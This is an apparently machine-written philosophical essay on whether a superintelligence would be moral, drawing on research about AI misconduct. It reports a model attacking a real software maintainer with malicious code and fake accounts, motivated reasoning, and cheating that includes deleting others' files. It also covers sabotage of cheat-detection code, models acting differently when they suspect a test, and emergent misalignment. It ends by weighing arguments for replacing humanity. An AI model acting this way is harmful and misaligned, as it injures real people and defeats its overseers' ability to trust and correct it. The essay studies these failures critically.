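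This list shows that highly intelligent, well-educated people can commit mass murder, but it does not rule out that intelligence and education make people less likely to do so. The defendants had run ministries and armed forces, and the leaders of almost any government would score well above average. Many senior German officials were lawyers, and doctorates were common among German lawyers. The banker Hjalmar Schacht, who scored highest at Nuremberg, was one of the three defendants the court acquitted.

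Both lists start with a small, unusual group and count the cases that fit. To find out whether intelligence made Germans less likely to support the Nazis, we would have to compare how often more and less intelligent people in the same circumstances supported them. Nobody has such data, but some figures for whole professions are discouraging. About 45 percent of German doctors joined the Nazi Party, a much higher share than in the general population. Nazi students also won control of the national student union in 1931, two years before Hitler took power.

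Even these figures don't separate intelligence from other influences. Doctors had careers to advance, and many benefited when the regime drove out their Jewish colleagues. Scientists with international reputations could find work abroad more easily than village schoolteachers could. Aaronson might still be right that the very greatest minds were more resistant than doctors or students, but nobody can tell, because there were too few such people and they had too many other reasons to oppose the regime.

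### Minds without human social instincts

The Swedish intelligence scale has nine levels, and the top one begins at an IQ of about 126. Nobody can safely extend a trend from that range to a mind that exceeds us as much as we exceed a mouse. The trend may also depend on people's concern for others. Suppose the good a person does is roughly her concern for others multiplied by her ability to act on it. Nearly everyone has some concern, so abler people will do more good on average, and researchers will find that intelligence goes with generosity. But an agent with no concern for others would do no good, however able it was.

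Intelligence might instead create some concern for others, as Singer's escalator of reason suggests, in which case even an agent that began with none could become kind. Studies of ordinary people can't easily distinguish these explanations, because almost nobody starts with no concern. Psychopaths come closest, but they still feel pain, grow up among people and often need others' help, whereas a paperclip maximiser might do none of these things.

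The differences could also work in our favour. An ethicist who thinks that eating beef is wrong may eat it because it tastes good, and a man who disapproves of his government may obey it because he is afraid. A machine might have no appetite or fear to overcome, so a weak moral motive could influence it more than it influences us. The machine would still need that motive, and people usually acquire theirs as small children, long before they can follow an ethical argument.

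## Moral knowledge and conduct in AI systems

Developers first train a language model to predict text from an enormous body of human writing, which includes advice columns, court judgments, sermons and moral philosophy. They later train it to be helpful and to refuse certain requests. A model can therefore know a great deal about right and wrong before anyone has tried to make it behave well, whereas children learn in the opposite order.

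### How well language models judge

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Americans read advice from both on dilemmas sent to the column, and rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. Some may just have liked how the model wrote, but its advice can't have been obviously bad.

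Models also make mistakes that a careful person would avoid. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) found that several models favoured inaction over action more strongly than people did. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could depend on the wording of the question. Such a model might answer "no" both when asked whether to report a colleague and when asked whether to keep quiet.

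*MoReBench* (2025), a test by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, grades how models reason about 1,000 moral scenarios. Models' scores in mathematics, coding and science did not predict how well they did on this test, and larger models were not reliably better. This is some evidence against the view that moral reasoning is just general reasoning applied to ethics. However, developers train models intensively on mathematics and code, so scores in those subjects may partly reflect practice rather than general reasoning ability.

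Present models already answer correctly when asked whether it is wrong to wipe out humanity to make paperclips, the question that matters most for the argument from moral truth. They may not know the answer in the moral realist's sense, however, since they could be repeating what people think.

### Curing cancer as quickly as possible

Older AI systems often misread their goals in ways no person would. Thorstad mentions one that was rewarded for keeping the number of dry tomatoes it could see low, so it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence making a similar mistake. It is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone alive several tumours so that it can run more medical trials.

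Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that language models make such disasters less likely. People can give these models goals in ordinary language instead of a formula, and the models understand much of what people leave unsaid, such as that someone who asks for a cancer cure wants fewer people to have cancer. Thorstad illustrated the argument by asking GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with Russell's goal. It listed sensible research strategies, but when he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused on the grounds that its aim would be to save lives and end suffering.

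The argument seems right about misunderstanding. It is now hard to believe that a superintelligence would give us all tumours because it didn't know what we meant by a cure. But a paperclip maximiser could know exactly what its makers meant and not care. Thorstad also raised the moral problem in the question, so the model only had to answer it. During a long task, a model may have to notice the problem by itself and give up a plan that is working.

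### An attack the model called harmful

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well AI models could break into a simulated computer network and had deliberately left them connected to the internet. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. Nobody came to harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions that went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

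Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated, so the attack could have been an honest mistake. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

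Once the summary included about four pieces of evidence that the victim was real, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits of its task. But the evidence did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 pieces in the summary, the model still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 runs.

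Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

The models' written reasoning gives some idea of how this happens. Depending on the model, between 11 and 57 percent of the runs in which it attacked contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A moral internalist could say that a model that attacks without considering whether the attack is wrong makes no moral judgment at that moment, and so lacks the motive that would come with one. This would save internalism, but it would also mean that an agent's knowledge that harming people is wrong doesn't protect anyone when the agent fails to apply it.

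When Mythos 5 did consider whether its target was real, it often reasoned badly. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, but a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive is to finish the task.

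Mythos 5 argued this way more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability can't explain it. This counts against the hope that better reasoners will find the moral truth and follow it, since they may also be better at finding excuses.

### Good conduct for different reasons

The same researchers ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking challenges to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test.

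| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
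| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail or had already run into difficulties. A more capable model with the same inclinations might have attacked. OpenAI's models did attack more often as they became more capable, from 0 percent for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

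The trend among Anthropic's models is more encouraging, because every one released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89 percent of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have thought there was nobody to hurt.

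Models also break rules they have just acknowledged. The Decoder reports that in an earlier UK AISI study of cheating on hacking tests, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

Cheating on more ordinary work varies widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a typical case in which an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file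 that another team was still using.

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, but probably not because it knew much less about honesty. Any of these models could explain why it is wrong to delete a colleague's work. General ability may explain some of the difference, since the models that cheated least are among the most capable and Flash is Google's name for its smaller, faster models. But the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that a developer's training methods matter too. These figures can't separate the two influences, because the companies with the most capable models may also work hardest to prevent cheating.

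### When bad training spreads

In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports the view that a model's petty cheating is a warning about what it would do when more is at stake. That would be reasonable if models that behave well or badly in one way tend to do so in others, as some experiments suggest.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about ethics or the future of humanity. The researchers then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions, about 20 percent of its answers were malicious or dangerous, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving harmful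 advice. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to these questions. In later experiments with GPT-4.1, a more capable model, the share rose to about half.

The spread seems to have depended on the assistant secretly harming someone who trusted it, not just on the flawed code. In one comparison, the assistant gave the same kind of code to a user who had requested it for a computer security class, and a model trained on these examples did not become malicious.

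Other kinds of bad advice have the same effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on harmful medical advice, reckless financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40 percent of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, while 99 percent were still coherent. Coherent answers don't prove that the models were as able as before, but on Railton's hypothesis one would expect more damage to their other abilities than this.

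In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked inside such models for an explanation and found a pattern of internal activity that they linked to a "toxic persona". In ordinary text, the pattern was strongest in passages such as quotations from morally dubious characters. A model behaved worse when the researchers strengthened the pattern and better when they weakened it. A few hundred examples of good conduct were enough to make a misbehaving model behave well again.

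A model probably learns from human writing what sort of character secretly sabotages people, and what else that character tends to say and do. Training it on one kind of sabotage can then bring out that character's other behavior. On this explanation, the bad conduct spreads because the model understands morality, since a model with no idea of malice could hardly work out how a malicious person would answer a question about ruling the world.

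These experiments fit the orthogonality thesis in one respect, because a little extra training can make a model kind or malicious while leaving its knowledge much the same. But they also indicate that training may not be able to combine values quite as freely as the thesis might suggest. For example, it may be hard to train a language model to sabotage programmers but treat everyone else decently.

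Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar spread under more realistic conditions, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where those tricks worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in other ways. When they asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 percent of runs.

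Ordinary safety training made this model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting was simpler and worked better. The model cheated just as much, but most of its other misconduct disappeared. As with the class on computer security, the same action had different effects depending on whether the context made it acceptable.

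### When good training spreads

If the effects of bad training can spread so far, the effects of good training might too. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), using older Claude models. After they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, it almost completely stopped misbehaving in a test that put it in fictional dilemmas of its own, even though giving advice is quite different from making the choice oneself. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explains how the company wants its models to act and why.

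Training on situations that closely resembled the test was less useful. It raised the model's score on that test but did not improve its conduct in separate audits. The model may have learned what to do in that kind of situation without learning anything it could apply elsewhere.

The result about advice contrasts with the studies of ethics professors, whose expertise seemed to make little difference to their conduct. One possible reason is that training a language model changes the same network that produces its actions, whereas a professor can change what she teaches about eating meat without changing her desire to eat it. The experiment doesn't show that moral knowledge improves conduct. The model's earlier training data probably included plenty of ethics, so the new training may have made it more likely to use what it had already learned.

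Training a model to behave well in some situations does not reliably make it behave well in others. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general assessment by people who work on these models, not an experiment, but it fits the behaviour of Mythos 5, which usually gave the right answer to a direct question and attacked anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to answering questions, but they couldn't check this without the details of that training.

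Training experiments are better evidence about what shapes conduct than comparisons of finished models, because the researchers changed the training and kept most other things the same. A few thousand examples were enough to make a knowledgeable model behave much worse, and different examples made one behave much better. Moral knowledge seems to affect how far the effects of such training spread, but it does not guarantee that a model will act well.

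### From language models to a superintelligence

None of this evidence can settle what a superintelligence would do. Every model in these comparisons learned from human writing, and its developers then trained it to behave well. If more capable models behave better, the reason could be their capability, what they learned from human writing, or their developers' efforts. A superintelligence might learn mostly by trial and error, with much less human text. If so, there would be less reason to expect it to have a decent character that training could bring out.

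A bad result doesn't settle the matter either. Someone who believes that intelligence leads to morality can say that Mythos 5 was not intelligent enough, just as they can say this of clever but immoral people. But that reply gives us no reason to expect a more intelligent mind to be good.

Good test results will also become harder to interpret. The models that most often suspected they were being tested were among the best behaved, and a superintelligence would presumably be much better at recognizing a test.

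Current AI models can write that an attack would harm someone and then carry it out, perhaps without comparing the statement with the action. A superintelligence would probably notice the conflict, but it might resolve it by dropping its objection to harming people rather than by abandoning the attack.

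## What morality would require of a superintelligence

Suppose a superintelligence knew the moral truth and always acted on it. The last premise of the argument from moral truth is that this machine would spare us, because moral truths forbid exterminating humanity.

It is hard to doubt that morality would prohibit a superintelligence from killing humanity to make paperclips, since hardly any moral theory gives weight to paperclips. But a perfectly moral machine would seek the best use of the Earth, which might not be keeping eight billion people on it. Whether it could rightly kill us for the sake of something valuable depends on what makes killing wrong.

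### Why killing is wrong

Marquis (1989), in *Why Abortion is Immoral*, argued that killing an ordinary adult is wrong because the victim loses a valuable future, including things she does not value yet but would have come to value. He rejected the idea that the main reason is the grief of the victim's friends, because killing a hermit is also wrong. If grief were the main reason, killing everyone at once would be less wrong than it seems, since nobody would be left to mourn. A painless death takes away as much of the future as a painful one, so on Marquis's account painless extermination would inflict one of the greatest possible losses on billions of people.

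Another account is that killing is wrong because it frustrates the victim's desire to live, along with most of her other desires. This also condemns painless extermination, because nearly everyone wants to live. Marquis objected that it is wrong to kill a suicidal teenager who has no such desire. He added that if death were bad only because we want to live, we could remove the badness by changing what we want. A superintelligence might be able to persuade or drug everyone into being content to die, and then kill them without frustrating anyone's desires. A defender can reply that most of us now want to keep our lives and our minds, and that changing our desires would frustrate those wishes.

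On a third account, people have a right not to be killed, which limits what others may do to them even for a good purpose. The usual example is a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy person for her organs. Fewer people would lose their futures if the surgeon killed her, but most people think the surgeon must not.

On all three accounts, killing everyone for no benefit would be wrong, but their verdicts can differ when the killing would create a great deal of good. Marquis claimed only a very strong presumption against killing, which compelling reasons can outweigh. If what matters is the total amount of good in people's futures, or the total number of satisfied desires, a machine might be able to make up for our deaths by creating other beings. A right not to be killed is supposed to rule out that exchange.

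### Turning people into pleasure

Classical utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one with the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering among its results. On this view, our deaths would be bad because we would miss out on future happiness, but the happiness of others could make up for this loss.

Bostrom, in *Science AMA series*, describes an AI that wants to fill the universe with "hedonium", matter organised in the best way to generate pleasure. It might make "computronium", matter organised in the best way to compute, and use it to run euphoric digital minds. Human brains would be a poor use of matter because they did not evolve for happiness. For example, our enjoyment of food fades as we eat, and we get bored with most pleasures.

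In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider what would follow if the energy that supports one person for a month could support ten digital minds for a year. Suppose that these minds can feel and that each is only as happy as an average person.

1. The energy that supports one person for a year would support 120 digital minds for a year.
2. The energy that supports eight billion people would support 960 billion digital minds.
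3. If people have 40 years left on average, killing everyone would destroy 320 billion years of happy life.
4. The digital minds would make up for that loss in four months (320 ÷ 960 of a year).

After that, the happy life gained would far exceed the happy life lost. Even if there were only a 1 percent chance that the digital minds could feel, their expected happy life would be 9.6 billion years per calendar year, compared with 8 billion for us. A utilitarian machine that simply maximised expected happiness would still replace us.

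Utilitarians have long known about this problem. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) quotes the philosopher Dale Jamieson, who called it the "Replacement Argument" in 1984. Knutsson points out that the new beings would not have to be much happier than we are. Classical utilitarianism implies that killing everyone in a paradise would be right if the replacements had slightly more well-being in total and no other available act led to more.

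One reply is that killing people almost never turns out for the best in real life. Utilitarians add that a good person should develop a character that makes her unwilling to kill, without calculating each time. Knutsson answers that killing everyone could still be the right act in some cases, even if a person with the best character would never do it. Both replies are also much weaker when applied to a superintelligence. People should distrust their own plans for mass murder because these rest on bad predictions and self-serving reasoning, but a perfectly moral superintelligence would have neither fault.

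Some utilitarians are happy for humanity to be replaced. Knutsson quotes Torbjörn Tännsjö, who imagines a sky in which every twinkling light is "a blissful robot" and asks why we would not step down for such beings. Tännsjö may be thinking of a peaceful change over several generations, which sounds much better than killing everyone. But in the numerical example, each year of waiting would mean 952 billion fewer years of happy life, so a strictly utilitarian machine would try to replace us quickly.

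### Keeping the Milky Way

Bostrom discussed this danger in *Superintelligence* (2014) and suggested a compromise. The machine could turn nearly all of the accessible universe into hedonium but leave the Milky Way to us. A hundred billion other galaxies would still be devoted to pleasure, and humans and animals could flourish here for billions of years. If all galaxies are equally useful, the machine would give up only one part in a hundred billion of the possible pleasure.

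Bostrom thought someone could prefer this compromise and still place great weight on morality. Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, disagreed. The compromise changes only what happens in the Milky Way, so he thought the pleasure in other galaxies was irrelevant to whether it is right. He supposed the Milky Way could hold 10²⁴ thriving beings if we kept it, or 10⁴⁵ even happier ones if the machine converted it. Keeping it would then be an enormous wrong by utilitarian standards. He compared pointing to the other galaxies to excusing a murder because seven billion people are still alive. Häggström admitted that he too preferred the compromise, but he did not think a utilitarian could justify it.

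He seems to be right about that. Classical utilitarianism requires the best available outcome, and an outcome that is 99.999999999 percent as good is not the best. The compromise makes more sense for people who disagree about morality or are unsure which view is correct. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources between humans and "super-beneficiaries", beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being:

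- Humans get everything.
- Super-beneficiaries get everything.
- Super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent and humans get 0.01 percent.

The last option is about 99.99 percent as good as the second by utilitarian standards. It may also be at least 90 percent as good for humans as getting everything, because digital minds would make the world much richer. Anyone unsure which side would win or which was right would have good reason to agree to it. Those reasons would not apply to a superintelligence that knew utilitarianism was true and could not lose.

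### A benevolent case against existence

The utilitarian machine would kill us to make room for something happier. A different machine might conclude that we are better off not existing, even if nothing takes our place. Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines a superintelligence that fully respects our interests and that we recognise as an authority on ethics. It reasons roughly as follows:

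1. Conscious beings on Earth suffer much more than they realise, and almost none of their lives contain as much joy as suffering.
2. Suffering is more urgent than joy. People already accept this when they think it matters more to help someone in pain than to make a happy person happier.
3. So the machine should minimise suffering and not try to maximise happiness.
4. Nobody can suffer from not existing.
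5. So it would be best for future conscious beings on this planet never to exist.

The machine decides that people reject this conclusion because evolution has given them an "existence bias", a drive to continue living whether or not life is good for them. Metzinger does not predict that this will happen, and he accepts that the first step may be false. He also denies that there are moral facts. His machine works out what follows from our own values, so the scenario would be possible even without them.

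The first step is hard to test. Most people say they are glad to be alive, but this is weak evidence that their lives are good if evolution made them overrate their lives. Häggström, who reports being mostly happy, takes this possibility seriously. Still, an explanation of why people might be wrong is not evidence that they are. The machine would need another measure of how good a life is, and would have to show that it was better than the opinion of the person living that life.

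The case is stronger for animals. Knutsson reports that two specialists rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10, and gave caged hens −8 and −7. But if only humans disappeared, there might be more wild animals, many of which starve or die young. A machine that cared only about suffering might therefore prefer to keep us alive and persuade us to help wild animals.

The fourth step, that nobody can suffer from not existing, is true, but nobody can enjoy not existing either. The step therefore supports the conclusion only if suffering counts for much more than joy. And as Marquis's account implies, death can be a loss for people who are already alive, even though they will not be there to suffer from it.

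Metzinger notes that anti-natalists, who think it is bad to come into existence, generally don't want to kill anyone but think people should stop having children. The superintelligence he imagines might therefore let everyone alive today live out their lives but prevent any new births. Each of us would be spared, but humanity would still end in about a century. Müller and Cannon may have something similar in mind when they write that there are arguments for human extinction as the best outcome ethically, "e.g., in an evolutionary framework". They add that extinction might not involve harming any humans and that they do not wish to advocate it, but they don't set out the arguments.

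In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor objects that the machine's conclusion would depend on what its makers meant by "ethics". If they told it to infer our values from our choices, it could never conclude that our wish to live is a bias, because we constantly choose to live. If they told it to work out what better-informed and more consistent versions of ourselves would want, it might reach that conclusion, depending on which of the many ways of making a person consistent it used. This is a good objection if, as Metzinger believes, there are no moral facts, but if there are, the machine might be able to check its makers' definition against them.

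### Would we rank as animals?

Many people think it is fine to kill a pig for bacon but terrible to kill a person for the same purpose, and they often justify this by pointing to the pig's lesser mind. A superintelligence could copy the argument:

1. It is permissible to kill beings with much lesser minds for a modest benefit.
2. Humans have much lesser minds than a superintelligence.
3. So a superintelligence may kill humans for a modest benefit.

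The second premise is true by definition. The simplest reply is to reject the first and say that what matters is the ability to suffer and enjoy life, which pigs and people share. This protects both, but it also means that people do something very wrong every day by killing pigs. Our protection would still be incomplete, since equal concern for everyone who can suffer could favour a being with richer interests.

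People who want to keep eating pigs can say that full moral status depends on being a person, which requires abilities such as planning one's life and thinking about right and wrong. On this view, everyone above the threshold has the same status, so a genius has no more right to kill an ordinary person than anyone else does. Shulman and Bostrom report that some philosophers think no being can have a higher status. Others, such as Shelly Kagan, think a mind that had whatever gives us our status to a superhuman degree could outrank us as we outrank animals.

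The threshold view has some support beyond its convenience for humans. Someone who understands what it means to lose her life, and who can object to it, has a complaint against her killer that a pig cannot make. She would still have that complaint if a more intelligent being existed. But like Gewirth's and Korsgaard's arguments, this one does not easily cover babies. The threshold is also suspect because humans chose it and put it just below themselves. A superintelligence might set it higher, just as it might adopt a stricter definition of agency.

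Marquis's account leaves the same gap. He thought it would be wrong to kill aliens whose futures are like ours, but left open which animals have such futures. A superintelligence that reasoned from its own case might ask whether our futures are enough like its own.

Even so, a high rank does not by itself give anyone a reason to kill. The machine would need some interest at stake, and if it had no experiences, it might have no moral status to rank. The argument is most effective against people who accept the first premise, since they can't easily complain if a superintelligence applies their own rule to them. But the rule may be wrong, and a machine that knew the moral truth would not adopt it just because we had.

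### Values that have nothing to do with us

All the arguments so far start from things humans care about, such as pleasure, suffering and rights. In an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, the philosopher Tim Mulgan considers a superintelligence that looks beyond these concerns. Any rational agent wants knowledge, because understanding the world helps it reach its goals. A superintelligence trying to understand why the universe exists might discover a God or a cosmic purpose, and this might change what it wants.

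Mulgan calls our usual optimism that such values would be good for us "illicitly anthropocentric", because superintelligences might discover a God to whom we are irrelevant. He also thinks that a reliably friendly machine must understand us from the inside, and that an agent with this understanding may also be able to discover higher values. Trying to make a machine friendly might therefore leave us worse off than not trying.

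This is possible, but a cosmic purpose would not necessarily be a moral one. If the universe existed to produce black holes, someone who learned this could still reasonably think it was wrong to drop anyone into one. Mulgan's scenario requires a purpose that overrides the interests of everyone who can suffer, and it is hard to see what could justify this.

Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) suggests that there may already be norms based on the preferences or agreements of powerful beings elsewhere. He thinks insisting on our own norms at all costs may be objectionable and unwise, like the selfishness of a person who pursues only his own interests. These beings' norms could be good or bad for us. Beings that expected to meet someone stronger might agree to protect the weak, but they might also agree to leave each planet to whoever controls it.

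### What would forbid our extermination

The most direct protection is a right not to be killed that no benefit to others can override. If people have this right, a perfectly moral superintelligence would not kill us, no matter how much hedonium it could make by doing so.

Many philosophers who believe in rights allow exceptions when the stakes are high enough, such as killing one innocent person to save a million. Creating 10⁴⁵ happy beings looks important enough to justify almost any exception, but those beings do not exist, and nobody misses out if the machine never creates them. The fourth step of Metzinger's argument therefore supports sparing humanity in this case. Violating a right to save a million people is much easier to defend than violating it to create a million new people.

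A harder case is killing in defence of others. A police officer may shoot someone who is about to commit murder, and Knutsson counts this among the least objectionable kinds of killing. If animals have rights too, a superintelligence might see itself as the officer and us as the murderers. But an officer may shoot only if there is no gentler way to stop the killer, and a superintelligence would have gentler ways to stop us.

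A right not to be killed would not guarantee our survival either. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a government that pays everyone the same basic income. If digital minds have an equal claim to it and can copy themselves quickly, each share would fall below what a human needs to live, though it could still support a digital mind. People could starve even if no one attacked them. To prevent this, we would also need a right to enough resources to live on, or limits on how fast digital minds may multiply.

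Another protection comes from the view that we have duties only to people who exist. Shulman and Bostrom quote Jan Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". On this view, the machine would have no duty to create happier beings, and it would have a duty not to harm us in order to create them. The strict version is hard to accept because it gives us no reason to prevent climate change for the sake of people not yet born. It would also protect us only until the digital minds existed, since they would then count as much as we do and might greatly outnumber us. Nor would it give the machine any reason to let humanity continue past the present generation for the sake of people not yet born.

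Finally, a machine that was unsure which moral theory was true might spare us out of caution. Suppose it thought utilitarianism was 90 percent likely and gave the remaining 10 percent to the view that killing us would violate our rights. Leaving us 0.01 percent of all resources would sacrifice very little value if utilitarianism is true and would avoid a terrible wrong if the rights view is true. Shulman and Bostrom find this compromise plausible but note that it depends on how one handles the uncertainty. If the machine just multiplied each theory's stakes by its probability, the vast numbers in the utilitarian calculation could outweigh everything else.

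This caution is also hard to reconcile with the argument from moral truth, whose second premise is that a superintelligence would know the moral truth. The more certain the machine is about morality, the less reason it has to hedge. Certainty would make us safer if people have rights, but if utilitarianism is true, the machine might spare us only because it is unsure.

The fifth premise is therefore much more secure if killing us would be pointless than if it would make room for happier beings. Most people, and most moral theories other than utilitarianism, would condemn replacing us in this way, which is a good reason to think it is wrong. But the same people expect a superintelligence to correct some of our moral beliefs, and they can't be sure this isn't one of them.

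### May we resist?

In a footnote, Dung considers the possibility that a moral superintelligence would end humanity because extinction was morally good. He writes that "in this case we probably ought not to resist it".

If classical utilitarianism is true, he is right. *When Mass Suicide Might be Morally Right*, an essay published by the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, describes an extreme case in which an AI gets more happiness from torturing and killing us than we would get from surviving. By utilitarian standards, we should not unplug it. Most readers will take this as a reason to reject utilitarianism, and they have a point, since we are more certain that we may unplug a sadistic AI than we are of any general theory of value.

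On other views, an outcome can be good and the victim can still be permitted to resist it. The healthy patient may push the surgeon away even if the operation would save the five others. Thomas Hobbes thought that a man condemned to death may resist his executioners, even if the sentence is lawful. So even if our extinction would be best, it does not follow that we have to cooperate.

Bernard Williams defended a kind of loyalty to our species in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who conclude that things will never improve in our part of the universe until they remove us. Some people might side with the aliens on principle, but Williams thought the only question left would be "Which side are you on?" Racists have asked the same question, and Shulman and Bostrom warn that appeals to one's own kind have often served to justify oppression. But refusing to die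 for others is different from claiming the right to rule them. A person who rejects every form of racial privilege may still defend her own life, and humanity as a whole may do the same.

We would also have a practical reason to resist a machine that announced that morality required our deaths, since it might be right, mistaken or lying. A paperclip maximiser would have reason to make the same announcement if it thought we would then give in. We could check the machine's argument, but a mind so much better at reasoning than ours could probably construct a bad argument in which we could find no mistake. If it concluded that everyone should die, we would have more reason to suspect a flaw somewhere than to believe it had made a moral discovery.

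Humans probably could not resist a superintelligence once it reached such a verdict, so the decision that matters comes earlier. Häggström points out that if hedonistic utilitarianism is true but does not automatically motivate every intelligent mind, the designers of a superintelligence would have to choose between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe. Gloor asks whether we would let a benevolent superintelligence conclude that our preference for existing is a bias, or would veto that conclusion in advance.

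Giving ourselves a general veto over moral conclusions we dislike would be a mistake, because slave owners would have used one to block abolition. A veto that covered only our survival would be much easier to defend. It would leave the superintelligence free to correct us about nearly everything else, including how we treat animals and digital minds.
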